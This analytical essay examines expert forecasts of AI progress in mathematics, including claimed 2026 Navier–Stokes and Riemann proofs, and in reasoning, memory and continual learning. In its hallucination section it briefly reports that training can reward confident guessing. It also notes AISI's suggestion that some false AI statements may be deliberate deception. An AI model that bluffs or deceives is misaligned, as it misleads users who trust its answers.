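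The superforecasters' reasons were quite specific. The human benchmark comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data may matter more than judgement. Organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, which gives them many chances to get lucky. Suppose, for illustration, that a system slightly worse than the benchmark has a 5% chance of beating it in any one round, and that rounds are independent. Over the 26 rounds in a year, its chance of winning at least once is

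1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%.

A forecaster who reasoned like this could give an early date while doubting that AI would soon match the best human forecasters.

The complaint is fair about the word "bullish", but it overstates how much the blog post left out. The post said the significance of the achievement was "debated", though it omitted the full report's explanation. Not every superforecaster thought the benchmark was easy. Good Judgment itself quotes one who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Like LEAP's own summaries, Good Judgment's claim about "many respondents" doesn't include a count.

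A second forecasting question would be more informative than a longer summary. The Institute could ask when an AI system will beat a newly recruited team of superforecasters answering the same questions at the same time. If superforecasters gave a much later date for that than for ForecastBench, their early forecasts would mostly reflect the benchmark's design. "Bullish" would have been a reasonable description if the two dates were close.

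## The arguments over the pace of progress and mathematics

The same few disagreements recur in LEAP's rationales on questions about mathematics, driverless taxis and society as a whole: whether recent trends will last, whether today's kind of AI can go much further, whether AI will speed up its own development, and how far to believe the people who build it. Mathematics is the best test so far, because LEAP has two questions about it and AI systems have since produced results that most of the panel thought unlikely before 2030.

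### Will the trend continue?

When LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath scores in the summer of 2025, the best score was 19%, up from about 1% in June 2024. High forecasters expected scores to keep rising, as they had on earlier tests. One noted that the best score on MATH, an older set of competition problems, went from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. They also thought developers could raise scores simply by letting models compute for longer on each problem. One suspected that existing models could get well over 30% with enough computing.

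Respondents with low forecasts often expected an S-shaped curve, with the fastest progress already over. Their best argument is that models solve the easy problems first, so a score can climb quickly and then stall at problems that need an ability the models lack. Murphy and colleagues report that one such respondent also said FrontierMath's designers aimed for the limit of human ability, while the makers of many older benchmarks chose problems just within AI's reach.

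An S-shaped curve doesn't by itself imply a low forecast. On the usual logistic curve, which runs from 0% to 100%, growth is fastest at 50%, and FrontierMath scores were still well below that. The best score reached 29% in August 2025, four months after the 19%. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rises by the same amount each month. Here it went from

ln(0.19 ÷ 0.81) = −1.45

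to

ln(0.29 ÷ 0.71) = −0.90.

That is a rise of 0.55 in four months, or nearly 0.14 a month. Another 28 months at this pace would bring the score to about 95% by the end of 2027, compared with the median expert forecast of 55%. A curve drawn through two points is unreliable, but a low forecaster who appeals to an S-curve must also explain why scores would level off well short of 100%.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, gave an early sign of which side was closer. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

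A reader's comment under the post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the size of the jump is not very informative. This uncertainty doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the question is about the best recorded score, whether or not luck contributed to it.

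### A better language model or a different kind of system

Panelists who expected scores to level off most often argued that language models are the wrong kind of system for advanced mathematics. One mathematician on the panel called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". Another wrote that the models can get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

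One expert gave the most careful version of this argument, supposing that the Millennium Prize Problems need insights that aren't recombinations of patterns in the training data. If so, developers would need a new approach, and the expert thought they would take longer to accept that alternatives were worth pursuing than to develop one. Several respondents suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules.

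High-forecast respondents replied that mathematics suits language models unusually well. People write it as text, and a computer can often check the answer, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. These respondents expected ordinary improvements to be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and tools such as Lean.

Doubts about current methods are also common outside LEAP. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

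This shows that the low forecasters' view of architecture is mainstream among researchers, but those researchers don't necessarily expect slow progress. Someone can believe that scaling alone will fail and also that researchers will find a missing ingredient within five years. The term "current approaches" is also vague, since a language model that writes proofs for Lean to check could count as a current approach or as a simple neurosymbolic system. A system could also become excellent at mathematics while remaining far from AGI.

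### AI research that speeds itself up

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and progress could accelerate without new ideas from people. A narrower version of this argument is that models can help produce their own training data. A model can attempt thousands of math problems, a computer can check the answers, and developers can train the model on the correct ones. One expert expected the leading laboratories to have "enormous amounts of math data" by 2031 if they thought it valuable.

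In reply, the low forecasters first cited shortages of energy, chips, production capacity and high-quality mathematical writing by people. One pointed out that making problems with a checkable answer is much harder once a model has passed the level of human experts, because somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

Their strongest point is that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it gets faster. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast, and the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, takes as long as before. The project then takes

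0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28

of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast.

But the 20% needn't stay fixed, because companies can buy more chips and AI may find methods that need fewer of them. The median forecast among LEAP's experts for the world's largest data centres is 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and they expect annual private investment in AI to double to $260 billion. Both sides can accept these numbers, but some respondents think the building boom is a bubble, while others think AI agents will earn enough to pay for it.

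### How far to believe the laboratories

On the Millennium Prize question, the dispute over laboratory leaders' statements was mostly about Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to a solution. One high-forecast respondent noted that a team of 20 at the company had been working on Navier–Stokes for three years. Low-forecast respondents who mentioned such statements pointed out that the companies had an interest in making them. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

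People can discount Hassabis's remark without thinking he is dishonest. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI is close to a solution, and thinks a leader would make such a remark 60% of the time if it were close and 15% of the time if it weren't. The remark is then four times as likely if a solution is close, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. Someone who differs only in thinking that leaders would make the remark 40% of the time when a solution isn't close ends up at about 14%.

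Hassabis's prediction has held up better than that of the Clay Institute's president, who had no product to sell, although a rival of Hassabis's company announced a solution. One good prediction doesn't make other executives' broader claims reliable. Insiders can also be too cautious. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, on the company's attempt at the six open problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

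### What the Millennium Prize forecasts were about

The experts' Millennium Prize forecasts in LEAP's second wave varied widely for every date.

| By the end of | Lowest quarter gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least | Highest tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Some of the spread comes from real disagreement about AI, including how close a system that can solve olympiad problems is to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Respondents with high forecasts often cited the gold-medal scores that AI systems had just achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician with a low forecast replied that olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

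Low-forecast respondents also stressed the base rate, one solution in 25 years. This is weaker support for a low forecast than it appears. If solutions come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t ÷ 25).

Counting from September 2025, this base rate gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' median forecasts are almost the same for the first two dates, at 10% and 20%. For 2040, the base rate is well above 30%, the upper limit of the lowest quarter of forecasts. A respondent who starts from the base rate and arrives at a low forecast must also assume that people would solve the problem without much help from AI, or that the Clay Institute would be slow to recognise the solution.

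If LEAP's question requires the prize itself, the two-year wait meant that a solution had to be published by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed, to count for 2027. On that reading, the forecast should be almost zero, like Mayland's. The median expert gave 10%, so many of the experts must either have missed the wait or assumed that a statement from the institute would be enough. A solution published as late as 2028 could still win the prize by 2030, so the many low-forecast respondents who argued that the wait made 2030 almost impossible as well overstated its effect. But the award would have to come faster than the only one so far, which came more than seven years after publication.

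The loose and strict readings of "substantially assist" add to the spread. To see how much such readings can matter, take two invented experts who both see a 60% chance that AI will solve one of the problems, or do much of the work, by the end of 2028. One reads the rules loosely, and gives a 95% chance that the Clay Institute says enough in time and a 90% chance that the five mathematicians call AI's part substantial. The other reads them strictly and gives 40% for each. Their forecasts for 2030 are

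0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 51%

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 10%.

These are almost exactly the cut-offs for the highest and lowest quarters of the real panel, even though the two experts agree completely about AI. The real spread surely comes from disagreement both about AI and about how the milestone will be judged, but one number per date can't separate the two. A survey could separate them by asking when AI will do the work, when the institute will say so, and how the five will vote.

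Two Metaculus questions use other wordings. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, written by the user isinlor (2020), sets no date and asks only whether AI will solve the next problem. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave this a 38% chance. This wording avoids the argument over base rates, because it doesn't matter how soon the next solution comes.

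### What has been solved, and who has checked it

On 1 September 2026, after rumours that someone had resolved two of the problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. It started with about 100 copies of the model working as agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000. According to The Pioneer, they ran for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced a proof about Navier–Stokes. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

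The proof shows that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can reach infinite speed in finite time, at which point the equations break down. The Clay Institute's official problem statement offers four routes to the prize. Two require proving that smooth flows stay smooth forever, and two require proving that they can break down. The breakdown routes allow an outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI claims to have proved both breakdown statements, C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

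People disagree about whether a solution that relies on an outside force should count. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the problem as the institute wrote it, but not the version many experts have in mind, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's method depends so heavily on the force that it may not extend to that version, so some mathematicians may see the result as exploiting a loophole. This disagreement, too, is about what the question means rather than about AI, and the official wording favours OpenAI.

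In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that they cover 377 problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that they include advances related to three of the five other open Millennium problems. Because these advances aren't solutions, the release doesn't bear directly on LEAP's question. OpenAI also warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

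On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. By early December, the three main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | What is public | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | A 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof | Anyone can run the Lean check; mathematicians believe the proof is correct |
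| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | A 79-page paper, released without a data file that a key step needs | Outsiders couldn't fully check it when it appeared |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | Two Lean organisations have certified it; no person has read all of it |

International Business Times reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users maintain. Since other people wrote Mathlib's version, the match makes it much less likely that the proof's formal statement differs from the real problem.

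The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that its process is "deliberately unhurried". Besides the two-year wait, the institute requires general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, notes that the institute has not yet offered a prize for either problem.

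This means no award can come in time for LEAP's 2027 date. A "yes" for 2027 would require the Forecasting Research Institute to accept a statement instead of an award. The September announcement is a weak basis for that because it uses the word "apparently", but a firmer statement could come at any time. An award by the end of 2030 is possible for both problems. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money, but that shouldn't matter because LEAP's rules require a report of a solution, not a winner.

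Someone must also decide whether AI contributed enough to the solution. By Port's account, the mathematicians at OpenAI coordinated the work but didn't contribute as experts, so it seems natural to credit AI with the solution. But LEAP's five mathematicians would have to ask whether people could have solved the problem without AI, and people were already close. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician, said everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be solved next. A strict voter could therefore reject a proof that AI wrote almost entirely by itself. The organisers could avoid this odd result by holding the vote only when people claim the solution and testify that AI helped, which seems to be the case the vote was meant for.

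Voters would also have to decide whether the work was original. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider worry that researchers may be unable to trust AI companies' tools with unpublished ideas. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. By November, Hindustan Times reports, the company was saying that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Nobody outside the company seems to have verified this.

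The Riemann proof is easier to classify because a person claims it and testifies to AI's help. Alpöge writes that he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In his example, one existing proof of a version of the hypothesis in a related setting relies on how many times a root is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the effect by chaining together a known construction, the theta lift, about √X times for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a stake in this account, but other mathematicians can examine the step itself.

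### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

The experts' median forecasts for the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers were 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. For 2030, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 60% to 90%, and 23% of the experts expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems. When Murphy and colleagues published these figures in November 2025, the best score was still 29%, so the 2025 forecast looked about right.

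Some low-forecast respondents on the Millennium Prize question had cited FrontierMath's hardest tier as evidence that AI was far from research mathematics. At the time, models solved fewer than 10% of the Tier 4 problems, which can take specialists weeks. A year later, that argument no longer held. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

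The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. Errors in the old version may have held scores down, but they can't explain much of the rise. The best score when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 was about 5%. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, that would have been

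5% ÷ 0.58 ≈ 9%

of the sound ones.

LEAP's question covers only the three easier tiers, and the 97.6% score is for Tier 4. But a system that solves nearly all of the hardest tier would very probably score above 75% on the corrected versions of the other three. If so, AI has reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early.

The official result may be much messier, because the Forecasting Research Institute's fallback is to test models on the April 2025 version, which contains the errors. If the answer key is wrong for a problem, a model that solves it correctly loses the point. If the key was wrong for all of the 42% of problems with errors, a perfect mathematician would score 58%, and the 75% forecast could never come true. If it was wrong for half of them, the ceiling would be 79%. Many of the errors may have been harmless, such as unclear wording that left the answer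 unchanged, so the real ceiling is probably higher than this. Still, forecasters who expected AI to solve 90% or more could lose points even if they were right about AI's ability. It would be fairer to use the corrected problems and explain the change, even though this departs from the published rules.

### Which arguments look weaker now

The argument that companies had no reason to work on mathematics has held up worst. One low forecaster wrote, "I don't think current companies are focused on solving math," and another saw few economic incentives to build systems for the Millennium problems. But OpenAI spent millions of dollars on them in a few days after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Hindustan Times describes mathematics as a form of marketing for both companies, a benefit that respondents missed if they considered only what a proof would sell for.

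The claim that language models can't do deep mathematics is also much harder to defend now. Its defenders can say that both proofs recombine known ideas, since Alpöge himself calls his argument a descendant of an older one and theta lifts weren't new, but the distinction between recombination and insight no longer supports a low forecast if recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People who think AI needs a new architecture have a better argument, because OpenAI's system was more than a larger language model. It consisted of thousands of agents exchanging messages, and Lean, a logical checker, verified the result. The 76% in the AAAI survey may still be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI. These results can't settle that, because many other kinds of work lack the precise rules of mathematics.

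The mathematician who distinguished olympiad problems from research was right about the difference but misjudged what it implied. AI systems went from solving olympiad problems to doing research in little more than a year. The base rate of one solution every 25 years looks like an even worse guide. If the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both stand, two solutions arrived within about 15 months of the survey. At the base rate, the chance of two or more in that time is about 1 in 800. AI may not fully explain the Navier–Stokes proof, since mathematicians had been closing in on it for years. Even so, the old rate deserves very little weight in forecasts for the remaining problems.

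The events are much weaker evidence about self-improving research. Proving a theorem needs no laboratory, clinical trial or building permit, and a computer can check the result. If OpenAI's effort had run at its peak size for the full 88 hours, it would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. Port estimates that it cost ten million dollars or more, which is affordable for one famous problem. Research that has to wait for experiments or new chips can't be sped up in the same way.

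Even in mathematics, more computing hasn't removed the bottleneck of human understanding. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's proof. No person fully understands the Riemann proof yet, though Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, but mathematicians will have at least two years of reading to do before the Clay Institute will consider it for the prize.

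## The arguments over reasoning, memory and self-correction

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it is much worse at checking a legal opinion or a business plan. Much of the dispute over what AI will still do badly in 2030 is about work that is hard for computers to check, where success in mathematics is a poor guide to AI's performance.

In LEAP's second wave, experts predicted what share of the expert panel would call each of seven cognitive limitations serious at the end of 2030. The list came from panelists' answers in the first wave, but Murphy and colleagues had offered hallucination, short task horizons and limited metacognition (a poor grasp of one's own thinking) as examples. Hallucination and limited metacognition were on the final list, though panelists might well have named them without a prompt.

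| Limitation | What the survey means by it | Median | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | AI can't reliably judge and correct its own thinking, or keep gaining abilities after training | 55% | 30% to 70% |
| Embodiment | AI is bad at handling input other than text and images, and at getting around the physical world | 50% | 30% to 75% |
| Generalisation | AI does badly on tasks unlike its training, and depends on the quality of human-made data | 50% | 25% to 60% |
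| Hallucination | AI gives plausible but false information | 35% | 20% to 60% |
| Shallow reasoning | AI's reasoning lacks depth outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20% to 57% |
| Collaboration between systems | AI systems can't negotiate and divide up work with one another | 30% | 10% to 40% |
| Long-term memory | AI can't keep and use information across sessions or long interactions | 20% | 10% to 40% |

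The 55% is a forecast of the share of panelists who will call the lack of metacognition a serious weakness, not the chance that AI will still lack it. For the same reason, the low forecasters are usually the optimists about AI. The medians for the seven weaknesses add up to 270%, so a forecaster who gave all seven median answers would expect the average panelist to call 2.7 of the weaknesses serious.

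Under the survey's definition, a limitation is serious if it still constrains AI's economic value or real-world impact. This standard is easy to meet. If hallucinations became a hundred times rarer but still kept AI from making medical decisions alone, a panelist could reasonably call them serious. In January 2031 the panelists will choose only between "agree" and "disagree", so they cannot report that a weakness has shrunk but still matters. A large share of them could therefore vote "agree" even after a great deal of progress.

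The public's median answer in LEAP was between 25% and 35% for each of the seven limitations. The experts' medians for metacognition, generalisation and embodiment were much higher, which suggests that the public expects faster progress than experts do on these three, although it usually expects slower progress. But the public's answers to the seven questions were so similar that people may just have had trouble telling the limitations apart.

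### Reasoning when the answer is hard to check

One likely cause of shallow reasoning is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This method suits mathematics very well, and it works best when scoring is easy and reliable. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about the barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive work. One barrier was weak performance on tasks that are hard to verify. For example, the results of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear, and even then they are hard to trace to that decision.

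Low forecasters expected tools and test-time compute (letting a model do more computing before it answers) to help. One pointed to "shocking levels of improvements" in a single year. A high forecaster accepted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, code and some sciences, but thought "robust informal reasoning about the messy open world" would probably need a new architecture.

Because of that concession, the proofs of 2026 don't refute the high forecasters. A fair test has to use work other than proofs. AISI suggests competitions that a computer can't grade, such as some essay prizes.

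*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, in fields that include finance, law and healthcare. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an AI system must pass one to unlock the next. Professionals wrote 16,125 marking criteria, about 27 per assignment, and an AI grader checks each submission against them. The best system was Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. With one chance to revise each failed submission, it passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

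The 47.7% makes the system look weaker than it was, because one failure also costs it all the later levels on that ladder. It passed 286 levels, and each of the 92 unfinished ladders ended in a single failure, so its success rate on the assignments it reached was

286 ÷ (286 + 92) = 76%.

That is impressive if AI's reasoning is shallow outside mathematics and coding, even though some of the roles are in software and data. High forecasters can fairly object that every criterion needs a single, unambiguous expected outcome. This excludes questions on which good professionals would disagree, which are a large part of what "messy" means.

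Still, the exam's creators suggest that developers could use its tasks to train models. If so, professionals can make some messy work checkable by writing down what a good result contains. The low forecasters' argument about reasoning depends on this working for most valuable tasks, while high forecasters must be right that there are many tasks for which nobody can write the criteria in advance.

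AI has done worse in field trials. AISI cites Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. But that trial began in 2025 with a much weaker model, so it is poor evidence about current systems.

### Tasks unlike the training data

A model generalises when it does well on tasks that differ from those in its training. Low forecasters expected generalisation to improve through methods such as transfer learning, which applies skills from one task to another, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems produce themselves. Some also expected models to get better at learning while they work on a problem. High forecasters often acknowledged progress but thought that failure on truly new tasks was built into the architecture.

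One high forecaster added that economists and policymakers in particular would still see such failures as a serious barrier. This argument concerns the panel's voters as much as AI. The question described the panel as 20% economists and 35% policy specialists, so the two groups could form a majority. An expert who thought these groups were slow to notice progress might forecast 60% while expecting engineers to solve most of the problem.

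The most striking evidence from 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions.

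A rise like this in six months is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't quite refute it. The foundation keeps the scored environments largely hidden, which makes them hard to memorise, but a company could still train its models on many similar games. Games also give immediate feedback and follow consistent rules, while a new employee may wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

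The survey's definition of poor generalisation also includes limited creativity, and on that point the mathematical results do count against high forecasters. Most of the experts AISI interviewed considered AI's failure to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming. They described AI agents that wrote papers by recycling existing ideas or pursuing uninteresting ones. A system that proves a famous open conjecture has done better than those agents, even if it combined known methods. AISI's other suggested signs of progress, such as more AI-generated hypotheses surviving later tests, would show whether this creativity extends to sciences where a computer can't check the answer.

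### Hallucination and the incentive to guess

Language models learn to produce likely text, and an invented citation can look just as likely as a real one. AISI points out that small errors can also compound over a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If errors are independent and none are corrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Making errors ten times rarer raises that to about 90%, which supports the low forecasters' view that imperfect fixes can achieve a lot.

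Most of the fixes they had in mind were outside the model. Retrieval software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, and verifiers, which are programs or other models, check the answer afterwards. High forecasters replied that hallucinations would remain a widely recognised problem in medicine and law, where one error can do great harm.

Lean can check mathematical proofs, but doctors have no similar tool for checking a diagnosis. Retrieval helps more with diagnosis, although a model can still misread a correctly retrieved document.

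Some hallucinations may not come from a lack of ability at all. AISI notes that training can reward models for making confident claims. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because guessing earns 0.1 points on average and honesty earns none. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, a model that is right with probability p earns on average

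p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is more than 75%.

Developers can change a scoring rule easily, but the model benefits only if it can distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance. That ability is part of metacognition, the weakness for which experts forecast the largest vote. Someone who forecasts 35% for hallucination and 55% for metacognition must therefore expect outside checks to prevent many hallucinations, or expect models to become good at judging single answers but stay bad at the rest of metacognition. AISI also suggests that some false statements may be deliberate deception, which neither retrieval nor better self-knowledge would fix.

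### Does memory belong to the model or the system?

A language model draws on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. Anything held only in the context window is lost when the session ends. Low forecasters expected developers to compensate by storing notes outside the model and using software to copy the relevant ones back into the context window. High forecasters on memory mostly agreed that this was improving, but doubted that it would let AI work "continuously over years like a human expert". Some mentioned context rot, the tendency of models to use information less well as the context fills up.

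Engineers call the software around a model its harness. It decides what the model sees, carries out the model's actions and stores notes for later. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any one company's models. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The two scores don't show improvement over time, because the model was the same. Of the points that the model missed with the standard harness, the second harness recovered

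(99.9 − 62.7) ÷ (100 − 62.7) = 99.7%.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is a fair warning against comparing the 99.9% with other models' standard scores. But a harness can't play the games by itself, so the model must have been able to do nearly all of the reasoning when given the right information.

The standard score is the better guide for comparing models. But LEAP's question is about "AI systems", so a weakness that a harness removes shouldn't count as serious, and the 99.9% figure is more relevant. One low forecaster had expected many memory problems to become solvable, but with solutions that were "expensive, brittle, or not universally applied". If every new job needed a harness that took specialists months to design, poor memory would still limit AI's economic value, and panelists could reasonably call it serious.

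ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns a skill within one environment, which is very different from remembering a client's habits for years. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests memory across a series of related problems. In one of its six domains, an AI system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A system that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

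A strong model might do well on such questions without learning anything. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question, and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it, its gain is 20 of a possible 80 points, or 25%. The best real system had a gain of 25.4%. A gain of 100% may be out of reach, since even a perfect learner has to explore at first, but the systems still missed much of what they could have learned.

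The best and simplest system was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier work in the context window. The same model gained less, 18.2%, when it kept a notepad that it updated as it worked. A more elaborate method, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system tested. This is evidence against the view of some low forecasters that purpose-built memory stores will solve the problem.

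It doesn't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 result. Keeping everything works while the history fits in the context window. After that, the system has to drop some of it, and a bad choice can remove the information needed next. OpenAI's method may be better at selecting what to keep, and the models that Asawa and colleagues tested were all older than Astra. However, even the systems with the full history relied too much on recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant, which a larger context window alone wouldn't correct.

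### Learning on the job

The limitation with the highest median covers metacognition and continual learning. Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors, questioning earlier assumptions and knowing when to ask for help. Continual learning means gaining new abilities after training ends. Murphy and colleagues found that few of the written reasons on this subject came from low forecasters, while many high forecasters were emphatic. "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]," one wrote. Yet a quarter of the experts forecast 30% or less, so these optimists seem to have been less keen to explain their forecasts.

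The exam of professional assignments comes with a formula that makes the technical choice clear. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for everything the harness stores, and e for new experience. Learning is then an update U that produces new weights, new stored notes or both:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

Changing the weights could, in principle, build a lesson into everything the model does. But training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which researchers had described by 1989. Changing only the model's notes avoids this, but the model then has to find the right note and apply it every time.

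People who follow AI closely disagree about whether notes are enough. The post *Perspectives on continual learning*, which reports a small survey of AI safety researchers, also quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who changed his mind in February 2026 after using Anthropic's Opus 4.6. While planning a project, the model looked through his earlier work, found that a dataset had needed an extra processing step two months before, and planned for it. Ball couldn't see how this differed from what a software engineer learns on the job.

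In the same month, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that stored skills and context would prove good enough within the year. He and the economist Samuel Hammond also pointed out that companies release better models every few months, so lessons built into one model's weights would have to be transferred to the next, while written notes carry over easily. This is a strong practical argument, because a company could have good reasons never to solve the harder problem of building lessons into the weights.

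Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median date for AI that learns white-collar work as easily as a person was 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development, gave the end of 2028. LEAP's date, the end of 2030, is between Patel's and Kokotajlo's.

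The results from 2026 fit the cautious view better. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This behavior meets the survey's definition of poor metacognition. Ball's example shows a model finding a useful old lesson, but an employee also has to notice when an old lesson is no longer true.

Feedback helped only a little on the professional assignments. When a system failed, it received a diagnosis and one more attempt. This raised the share of levels completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness, and some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone. The 76% success rate isn't evidence of learning either, because a capable system might pass many of the assignments without using anything from the earlier ones. Running each system again with its stored notes erased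 would show how much the notes contributed.

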